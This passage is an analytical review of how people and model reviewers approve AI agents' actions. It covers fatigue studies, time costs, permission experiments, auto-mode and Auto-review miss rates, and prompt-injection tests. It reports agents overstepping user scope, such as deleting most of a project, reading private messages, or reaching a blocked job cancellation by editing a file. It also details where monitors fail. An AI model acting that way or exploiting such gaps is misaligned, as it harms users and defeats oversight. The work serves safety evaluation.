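Public complaints about agents come from people with a lot at stake. Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026, including 205 posts on the software platform GitHub. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe incidents with confirmed harm, 49 describe demonstrated attacks, and the rest describe weaknesses that hadn't yet caused known harm.

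Zhong, Liao and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. These add up to 111, so six reports must involve both problems.

In most of these 105 cases, the person never had a chance to refuse. Users turned off the requests because they didn't want to answer hundreds of them per session. One user of the code editor Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

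The 31 uninformative requests are a different kind of failure. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in the script run. Reading the request more slowly wouldn't help, because it doesn't show the dangerous code.

These reports can't show how often users catch dangerous commands, because a user who refuses one has nothing to complain about and successful reviews rarely become public. The counts also depend on judgment. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the whole set, and then reviewed its work. Still, the harm can be serious. In cases with a known outcome, 40% of victims couldn't fully recover what they had lost.

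Besides user review, the model's own mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the software around it contributed to 218. Many of these faults would have remained even with better user review.

### Older research on warnings and alerts

People often ignored security messages long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarizes three earlier studies. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept consent dialogs out of habit if they look like familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few users noticed or understood the permissions that apps asked for during installation. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that how well browser warnings worked depended strongly on their design.

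Psychologists call the general effect habituation, a weakening response to something a person encounters repeatedly. It also occurs in medicine, where computer systems warn doctors about problems such as risky drug combinations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues, which found that clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the alerts became more frequent and repetitive.

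A clinician who overrides an alert and a developer who approves a request both get back to work quickly by letting a risky action go ahead. But the clinician chose the drug, while the developer is judging an action that the agent chose, possibly for reasons buried in a long session. The new problem, according to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, is that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action at all, as with the setup script.

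Given this history, people will probably pay less attention to agents' requests over time too. Michael and Roesner (2026) predict the same in *How Agents Ask for Permission* for commercial agents that rely on their users to enforce permissions. But browser users in 2013 saw security warnings only now and then, so the older studies don't show how fast attention falls when a developer sees dozens of requests in an afternoon, as may happen with agents. Akhawe and Felt's result also suggests that the decline isn't inevitable, since a different design could lead to different behavior.

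### Whether better design could restore judgment

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents get poor oversight because designers build them around the agent's work instead of the reviewer's needs. They propose changes to the interface that would make people think before they approve:

- Reviewers could write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- At risky moments, the software could ask a question such as what assumption the approval rests on.
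- The agent could finish a unit of work and show all the related changes together.
- Automatic checks could deal with whatever doesn't need human judgment.

Mitchell and colleagues don't expect a better interface to be enough. Employers would also have to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks and stop rewarding people for the amount of work they approve. They also want employers to plant errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining.

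Beyond approval fatigue, they argue that using AI systems gradually erodes the skills people need for oversight, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Approvals can also make the agent worse. If developers train a model on approvals from tired people, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that get approved whether or not the work is good.

The evidence for lost skills comes mostly from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and from people's accounts of their own experience. Anthropic's experiment doesn't test for lost skills. The testers' catch rate fell within a single session, too quickly for lost skill to be the likely cause.

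Even if fatigue caused the whole decline during a session in the experiment, a break could at best bring the catch rate back to its early level of about 17%. Raising it further would require changing what reviewers see, what they have to do before approving, or how often a request deserves their attention.

Showing people more information may not help much. In the browser game, the most frequently missed threat was a command to run an analysis script. 64.7% of players approved the command, even though the log above the request contained the script's text, including the part that sent data to an outside server. In the practitioner survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip the agent's explanation of its reasoning because they are short of time, tired or overwhelmed by the amount of text. A short description of the effect, such as "this sends your project files to an unknown server",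 might work better than a longer log.

Asking people to approve plans instead of commands is another possibility, since Claude Code users often reject plans. But people who engage with a proposal can still follow the agent's lead. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. At a point with more than one reasonable choice, 86% chose the option the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favor. Because the assignment was random, the analysts' own preferences can't explain the agreement. The choices were all defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake here, but it could be one if an attacker had influenced the agent's preference.

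The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues doesn't report a test of its proposals on people who approve agents' actions. The planted-command method would suit such a test. Researchers could give one group ordinary requests and another group redesigned ones, place the dangerous command at a random point, and count how many reviewers catch it and how many harmless requests they refuse. They would also have to time the reviewers, because most of the proposals work by slowing people down.

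## Reviewer time and the cost of interruption

Two people can answer the same number of approval requests with very different amounts of effort. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers each answered 12 requests, half of them for actions that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four request screens:

| What the screen shows | Median time per decision | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
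|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Also the exact details of the tool call | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organized around the action's overall effect | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% |

The last screen doubles the time per request compared with the first and cuts unsafe approvals by more than half, but the request count is 12 with both. The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two screens could be due to chance.

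Whether the extra 17 seconds are worth it depends on how common unsafe requests are. In the experiment, reviewers spent about 110 extra seconds for each unsafe approval avoided. If only one request in 200 were unsafe and the better screen helped just as much, they would spend about three extra hours for each one avoided.

### Four parts of the cost

Reading and deciding is only one part of what requests cost. A fuller formula is

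Cost = S + (d_1 + … + d_n) + b × r + w × W

S is the time a person spends writing rules in advance, and d_1 to d_n are the times they take to read and decide each of n requests. b is the number of separate interruptions, and r is the average time the person needs to get back into interrupted work. W is the total delay to the agent's work, and w converts a minute of delay into minutes of the person's time. HITL load measures only n, and only for completed tasks.

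Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, use a similar breakdown for clarifying questions. Their model counts one cost when an agent notifies a person, another when the person answers, and a third for each period a task stays unfinished. If the agent finds the answer first, it can withdraw the question, which avoids the answering cost but not the notification cost. An agent could also withdraw an approval request after finding a route that needs no permission.

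### An experiment with three ways of giving permission

Ting Yan's August 2026 experiment, described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured setup and decision time. The 113 participants, all U.S. residents who worked outside the software industry, supervised a scripted assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, including sorting email and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the user's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

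Participants used one of three designs:

- With approval of every action, they allowed or refused all 18.
- With model review, a language model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. The model made these decisions before the study, so they were the same for everyone.
- With their own rules, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

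| | Approve every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Mean requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Mean intervention time | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s, including setup |
| Decision time per request | 7.9 s | 12.0 s | 9.0 s |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Yan reports 3,414.6 seconds of decision time for the 381 requests in this group, or 9.0 seconds each. That is about 98 seconds per person, which leaves about 31 of the 128.8 seconds for writing the four rules. Dividing the full 128.8 seconds by 10.9 requests would give 11.8 seconds each, but would count rule-writing as decision time. Participants took about 11 minutes in all, so none of these totals covers the whole time they spent following the assistant.

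### Fewer requests saved little time

Model review removed 44% of the requests but only 16% of the intervention time. The two groups differed by eight requests and 22.1 seconds, or 2.8 seconds per request removed. Most of the removed requests were for obvious steps, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations. People who had to approve everything probably clicked through these quickly and spent longer on questions such as whether the assistant could read their bank transactions.

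Participants with model review also knew that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, which may have made them read more slowly. The group averages can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the average time per request rose as the number of requests fell.

Participants who chose their own rules got 7.1 fewer requests than those who approved every action, but the rules account for only about two of these. The other five come from actions outside the four categories, which ran without a request regardless of the rules. Even someone who chose "ask" for every category got only 13 requests.

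Total time was not reliably lower either. After statistical adjustment, participants with their own rules spent 12.9 seconds less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval: 46.3 seconds less to 20.6 seconds more). Yan expects the saving to grow with use, because people write the rules only once. Based on these averages, a second identical day would take about 98 seconds instead of 142 if nobody revised their rules. Participants' ratings of how hard the work felt didn't differ reliably between their own rules and the other designs.

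### People approved more overreach under their own rules

Participants with their own rules also got less protection. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), or about 1.4 more unwanted actions per person. They blocked 14.5 points less than people with model review (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

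Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision until the agent tried to act. As a result, participants received approval requests for 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions, and they approved 133 of them.

Selection explains only about 6 points of the 26-point gap in approval rates. Someone who would always refuse access to private data may choose "never", which removes their refusals from the answers and raises the approval rate. But "never" rules blocked only 31 of the 245 overreaching actions. Counting all 245, 60.4% ran, compared with 40.3% when people were asked to approve every action.

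People can have good reason to approve overreach. Of the participants who were asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have been glad of the call. But participants with their own rules approved a larger share of requests for each of the seven overreaching actions, including reading private messages (74%, against 35% of those asked to approve every action). They also approved 24 of the 56 requests for actions they had said "never" to before the task.

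Yan at first assigned participants at random but later recruited more people for the own-rules group only. These late recruits don't explain the result, because the gap between participants writing their own rules and approving every action was 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2) among the 94 first-wave participants, 16 of whom wrote rules.

Other limits are harder to check. The assistant followed a script, the session was short, and no real money or messages were at risk. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that writing rules made people less careful. Narrower rules, such as a spending limit, might also have led fewer people to choose "ask". The blocking rates aren't comparable with those from Anthropic's experiment, because overreach made up 7 of the 18 actions here, while each of Anthropic's 1,053 testers saw a single planted command.

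### Getting back to interrupted work

Yan's participants had no other work to return to, but a developer or office worker usually does. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 people at their organization for two weeks. They divided the response to an email or chat alert into three phases: preparing to leave the current task, the diversion itself, and resuming the task. They counted a person as having resumed once that person spent more than 15 seconds in the program they had left.

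An email alert diverted people for 9 minutes 33 seconds on average. Those who responded at once took another 16 minutes 33 seconds to resume their task. For chat messages, the averages were 8 minutes and about 11 minutes.

Counting 16 minutes for every approval request would be wrong. People in the study often moved on to other email and other programs, so much of the delay was their own choice. The standard deviation was over 27 minutes, so some very long absences pulled up the average. An approval request also needs only a yes or no, often in a window that is already open. But as in the study, a few seconds spent answering can lead to a much longer break.

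Short interruptions can also cause mistakes. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) gave people a task that required keeping their place in a series of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Other kinds of error didn't increase. The average decision in Yan's experiment took longer than either interruption, so approval requests could plausibly cause such mistakes in the reviewer's own work, and timing the reviewer's answers would not detect them.

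Studies disagree on whether interruptions slow people down. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people finished interrupted tasks faster and just as well, but with more stress, frustration and effort. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports that interrupted tasks took longer but stress didn't change. Evaluators therefore have no standard number of seconds to add for each interruption. They can measure the effect on the work they are studying or report results for a range of values.

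### When to ask

An agent can reduce the cost of a request by choosing when to make it. *Considering Costs of Interruption and Deferral in Routing Interpersonal Communications*, by Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues, describes a system that made this choice for phone calls. The system compared the estimated cost of interrupting the person now with the cost of putting the caller off, then connected or rescheduled the call. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible estimated the cost of interrupting from signs such as the person's computer activity and sounds in the room. An agent could likewise hold a request until its user reached a pause, provided that the delay did little harm.

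A slow answer to an approval request holds up the work if the agent can't do anything else while it waits. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five harnesses (the software that runs a model and its tools) and found that four wait indefinitely for an answer. A request that appears just after the user leaves for lunch can stop the work for an hour. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes an alternative in which the software saves the proposed action and the agent continues with other tasks. If the user approves, the saved action runs unchanged.

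The problem gets harder when several agents share one person. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no ranking that scores each task separately always gives the best order for answering questions, because answering one agent makes the others wait. Their method accounts for how pairs of tasks delay each other. In simulations, it lowered total cost by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

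People lose time while the agent works, too. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 daily users of agents. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors, though this tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven also switched to other work, which fragmented their attention. One said a run might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Because an agent may need input at any moment, users who switch to other work still have to keep track of the agent. Even an agent that never asks for input can take up attention if its user doesn't know that it won't ask. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), most developers found supervising agents demanding even when their workload had fallen.

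Some interruptions save time, however. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models the time people need to confirm a result, find the first mistake, correct it and wait while the agent redoes the work. Frequent checks take more confirmation time, while rare checks leave more steps to search and redo. In a test with 48 people and a simulated agent, checks scheduled using this model cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end. People were checking whether the work was correct, not granting permission, but someone who reads an approval request may also notice that the agent is doing the task wrong.

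### Ten requests, scattered or grouped

Suppose an agent needs ten approvals during a one-hour job, one every six minutes, while its user works on something else. Each decision takes 8 seconds, close to Yan's average for people who approved every action. We assume the user takes one minute to return to work after each interruption.

| | Ten separate interruptions | All ten together at the end |
|---|---|---|
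| Reading and deciding | 80 s | 80 s |
| Returning to work | 600 s | 60 s |
| Total time for the user | 680 s | 140 s |
| Average delay per action | Almost none | 27 minutes |

Grouping saves the user nine minutes, but the ten actions wait a total of 270 minutes. It would still save time even if people read grouped requests more carefully and spent up to 62 seconds on each. Grouping is worthwhile unless avoiding a one-minute delay to one action is worth more than two seconds of the user's time. Grouping is probably fine for routine invoices, but not for messages to customers during an outage.

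The saving depends heavily on what the user is doing. A user who is watching the agent anyway has no other work to return to, so both arrangements take 80 seconds. At the other extreme, using the average resumption time from Iqbal and Horvitz would add 2 hours 45 minutes of recovery to a one-hour job, which is impossible.

Approval requests can also be grouped only when the actions don't depend on each other's results. If an agent has to send a question and read the reply before its next step, it can't hold the question for a grouped request at the end. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends grouping related operations into one clearly scoped request, which should be easier to review than a list of unrelated actions.

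HITL load would be 10 in both arrangements because ten actions fail the policy check. A product that counts request screens would record ten in the first arrangement and one in the second. The user's time differs by a factor of about five, so both counts give the wrong ratio.

### What a benchmark can time

An automated benchmark can record some parts of the cost, but the rest require people:

| Quantity | Automated benchmark | Study with people |
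|---|---|---|
| Number of requests and gaps between them | Yes | Yes |
| Delay to the agent's work | Only with assumed response times | Yes |
| Time to read and decide | No | Yes |
| Time to write rules | No | Yes |
| Time to return to other work | No | Only if participants have other work |

Benchmarks could start logging when each request comes up, how much text it contains, and whether the agent has other work to do while it waits. Anyone could then calculate the delay for a user who answers in ten seconds or in an hour.

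Product logs contain real response times, but these can include time when the user was away. If a user comes back after 40 minutes and decides in 8 seconds, the response time is still about 40 minutes. To separate the wait from the decision, the log would also need to record when the user opened the request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking both how long requests wait in the queue and how long reviewers spend on them, and setting a maximum load per reviewer. Above that limit, the company would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

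Studies that time human reviewers need a clear rule for when timing stops. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people judged whether an agent had completed its task correctly. The researchers stopped timing when a participant submitted a judgment, which excluded the time spent rating confidence and writing a justification. They also set a soft limit of five minutes per task, which may have shortened the slowest reviews. Where a person has to take over from an agent, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends recording both the time until the person responds and the time until they are in competent control.

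Researchers could combine the two kinds of evidence by timing people on a sample of each type of request, then multiplying the average time for each type by the benchmark's count of that type. Using a single average for all requests could make the estimate badly wrong. In Yan's experiment, model review removed eight requests. At the average of 7.9 seconds per request, this would have saved 63 seconds, almost three times the actual difference of 22 seconds.

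## Replacing the human reviewer with a model

A model can answer most approval requests in a few seconds without taking the user's time. Anthropic offers a model reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, and OpenAI offers one in Codex called Auto-review. Auto mode refused 89% of the planted commands that most testers approved. It became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Approval requests are now the exception for many users, so counting them misses most of the costs and risks.

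### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts proposed actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run without review, on the grounds that developers can inspect and undo them with version control.
3. A model reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

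Broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, stop applying in auto mode because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

The review has two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block if in doubt, gives a one-word answer. Actions that pass the filter run immediately. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons through the same material before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower stage seldom runs.

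The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something, and the tool results because they may contain injected instructions. The drawback is that the reviewer lacks context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether that ID came from a search or the agent made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few of the missing facts, such as whether a project contains uncommitted work that a command would discard.

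When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user for approval. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the request. If no user is available, the action stays blocked and the agent continues. Users can also write rules that make certain actions always require their approval.

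*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. But the article doesn't define an interruption or give the underlying times. It also appeared a week before the default changed, so the figure probably compares people who had chosen auto mode with people who hadn't. People with long, routine jobs may have been more likely to choose it.

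### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

Codex works inside a sandbox, where its actions need no review. Auto-review decides what happens when the agent asks to do something outside it, such as using the network or editing files elsewhere. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

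- 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7.
- After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

With manual approval, all 720 stops would have interrupted someone. Going from 720 stops to three is a 240-fold reduction, in line with the "roughly 200x" that Trębacz and colleagues report overall. That factor depends on how much the sandbox allows. A stricter sandbox would send more routine actions to the reviewer, which would make the reduction look larger without interrupting the user any less than a well-fitting sandbox would. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation recommends adjusting the sandbox if too many ordinary actions need review.

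Auto-review approves about 99% of the actions it reviews. Trębacz and colleagues calculated this rate on requests that users had approved, so it mainly shows that Auto-review rarely blocks what a person would have allowed, and doesn't measure its accuracy.

Trębacz and colleagues measured the catch rate on synthetic cases. The reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking on its low reasoning setting, refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving stolen secrets, uploads or outside code. With other categories included, such as destructive deletions, the prompt-injection figure drops to 90.2%. They attribute most of these extra misses to cases that weren't serious enough to refuse.

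Unlike auto mode, Auto-review gets tool results and can look things up itself, as long as it changes nothing. It stops the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one more attempt at a refused action, but the reviewer model checks that attempt too, takes the user's approval only as advice, and can still refuse.

### Error rates on real work

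Anthropic published its first error rates for auto mode in March 2026, when the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreach missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cuts wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the filter correctly flagged. Suppose 50 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The filter alone would block about 846 harmless actions and miss three dangerous ones. Both stages together would block about 40 harmless actions and miss eight or nine dangerous ones. The reasoning stage therefore prevents about 155 wrongful blocks for each extra dangerous action it lets through. That is a good trade if the dangerous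 actions only delete scratch files, but a terrible one if they delete customer records.

The 17% is also a rough estimate, because it is based on nine misses among 52 actions (95% confidence interval about 9% to 30%). The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to detect.

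In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but overestimated what the user had permitted. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but found no change that was worth its side effects.

### Why an independent test found 81%

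*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark designed to test this weakness. It contains 128 requests for an agent to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clean up stored files. Some name the exact target, while others are as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each test environment also contains similar items that the agent should leave alone, such as a colleague's jobs.

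The benchmark tested auto mode as it was in April 2026, with Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected items outside the permitted set. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 run, a miss rate of 81.0%.

Unreviewed file edits explain part of this. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them, which had the same effect in the test. Ji and colleagues don't consider this an attempt to evade review, since the agent was using the most natural tool available. Of the 93 edits that ran without review, 51 were outside the permitted set.

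But auto mode also missed 64 of the 91 out-of-scope actions it did review, or 70.3%, and blocked 22 of 69 permitted ones. If it had also reviewed the edits, with the same accuracy, the overall miss rate would have fallen only from 81% to about 70%. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode, only slightly more than the 29.7% it completed safely with no checks.

The 17% and 81% miss rates come from different kinds of actions. Anthropic's sample contains cases of overreach during ordinary work that were clear enough for someone to notice. In AmPermBench, permitted and forbidden targets are similar, and it may be unclear from the request which is which. The rates of wrongful blocking also differ because most actions in ordinary traffic are plainly harmless, whereas AmPermBench consists of deletions, cancellations and restarts, which look risky even if the user wants them. Ji and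 colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate directly with Anthropic's.

The benchmark's definition of "permitted" also matters. Ji and colleagues say their labels mechanically apply the limits in each request. But Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark in newer products for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, and found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one request asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without specifying whose files. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, but a careful human reviewer couldn't have known that from the request either.

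So the 81% is roughly the share of wrong guesses that auto mode lets through when a request doesn't state its limits. It doesn't mean that auto mode ignores four out of five of its users' instructions, but the wrong guesses could still delete a colleague's work.

The table compares the results by version. Qwen Code is another programming agent with a model reviewer.

| Test | Version | Out-of-scope actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
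|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real work | Auto mode, March 2026 | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | Auto mode, April 2026 | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Ji and colleagues, reviewed actions only | Auto mode, April 2026 | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Code 2.1.311, with Sonnet 5 as reviewer | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Yang and colleagues | Codex 0.164.0, with GPT-5.6 Luna as reviewer | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
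| Yang and colleagues | Qwen Code 0.26.1, with Qwen 3.7 Max as reviewer | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

The newer result for Claude Code isn't good evidence of improvement, because the number of misses varied from 10 to 16 when Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions. In the Codex test, the reviewer also had to approve changes inside the sandbox, which Codex normally allows without review.

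Adding the missing limits to each request helped much more than switching to a stronger reviewer or giving it more context. On the same recorded actions, misses fell from 67% to 8% for Claude Code, from 92% to 20–26% for Codex, and from 80% to 20% for Qwen Code. Wrongful blocks also fell for all three agents. When the agents got the fuller requests from the start, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. However, Yang and colleagues took these limits from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would probably leave some out.

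The test with a stronger reviewer also shows that a miss rate alone can be misleading. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one. But the model refused every second-stage review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

### Hardening and prompt injection

Anthropic reported further tests when it made auto mode the default. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic the ones that succeeded. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The reviewer's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

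Anthropic had not seen some of those attacks. Among these, auto mode now caught about half of the ones it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. The reviewer's improvement therefore extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. The 7% doesn't replace the earlier 17%, though, because deliberate attacks are a different problem from an agent that is too eager to help.

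Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each on Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5:

| Agent | Successful attacks without a reviewer | Successful attacks with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (three models) | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models themselves resisted nearly every attack, since an average of 0.09% over three models is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. That left auto mode almost nothing to stop, although Anthropic presents the zero as a success for auto mode. Auto-review, by contrast, cut successful attacks on Codex by more than two thirds. The test is evidence that Claude Code was safer as a whole, not that its reviewer was better. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published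 the results. OpenAI's own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and later tests also found successful attacks on model reviewers.

### What the flagged sessions can show

Anthropic compared flagged work sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode did better at every level of severity, so the result doesn't depend on the threshold Anthropic chose for "serious".

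Which mode has more flagged sessions with serious harm depends on how often the safety system flags each kind of session. Suppose it flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 flagged manual sessions would involve serious harm (6.3% of 1,000), compared with 72 in auto mode (2.4% of 3,000). Auto mode would have more such sessions whenever its flag rate was more than about 2.6 times the manual rate. Anthropic didn't publish the two flag rates, which would settle this comparison but wouldn't correct for harm the system failed to flag.

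### What to count once few requests remain

In OpenAI's example, a person had to step in after only three of 10,000 actions. An evaluation that counted only approval requests would measure almost no cost, although several costs have moved elsewhere.

Wrongful blocks are the most obvious of these. If auto mode blocks each harmless action with an independent probability of 0.4%, a session with 100 harmless actions has about a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice, wrongful blocks cluster in certain kinds of work. On AmPermBench, for example, auto mode blocked 13 of 40 permitted service restarts. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto contained a block, but that figure includes justified blocks.

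A block usually leads to a retry, which complicates the count. Ji and colleagues found that agents retried blocked restarts one at a time, which increased the number of both actions and wrongful blocks. Evaluators could avoid this by grouping attempts at the same result. Grouping would also reveal when an agent achieves a blocked result by another route. In one AmPermBench example, auto mode blocks a command to cancel a job but allows a file edit that removes the same job from the list.

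Model reviews also take time and computation, though they take less of the user's time than human review. In *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model reviewer took a median of 3.3 seconds per command. At that speed, the 720 reviews in OpenAI's example would delay the agent by about 40 minutes. A person who needed 7.9 seconds per request, the average in Ting Yan's experiment, would spend about 95 minutes on them, plus the time needed to get back to other work.

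Few requests still reach a person when a model reviews actions first, but those requests are more likely to be dangerous. If 50 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, auto mode's published error rates imply that about half of its blocks are justified. A person who gets a request after repeated blocks is therefore much more likely to see a dangerous action than a person asked to approve every action. Reviewers may do better when danger is this common, as players of the browser game did, or they may assume that the model is being overcautious again. Catch rates from ordinary prompts don't show which is more likely, so evaluators would need to test people on the requests that a model reviewer passes on.

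The most important addition is harm from actions that nobody was asked to approve. Wu, Chen and colleagues measure it by checking the files at the end of each task. In their benchmark, a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also has a safe version with the same request and command, so a reviewer that looks only at the text can't tell the two apart. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

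Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in a sealed environment first and shows the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer in Claude Code, the share of tasks with harm fell to 6.9%. Caper blocked 2.0% of the safe versions, while auto mode blocked 3.9%. These tests used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, so they are better evidence about the two designs than about auto mode with Anthropic's models. Caper also can't undo effects outside the sealed environment, such as a sent email.

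This way of counting harm also includes harm from bad guesses. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), agents working from incomplete instructions crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Auto mode may make such guesses more common, because it encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions. In the reruns by Yang and colleagues, stating the limits eliminated out-of-scope actions. Asking about the limits at the start might therefore prevent more harm than reviewing every action later, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many questions that would take.

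## Combining task success, attacks, requests and reviewer error

The number of approval requests doesn't determine how much harm a defense prevents, because that also depends on how people answer. One equation connects the two:

harm let through = dangerous actions run without asking + dangerous actions sent to a person and approved

Let D_run be the number of dangerous actions that run without a request, D_ask the number sent to a person, and c that person's catch rate. Then

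H = D_run + D_ask × (1 − c)

Dangerous actions that the software refuses by itself add nothing to H.

### The catch rate at which asking is safer

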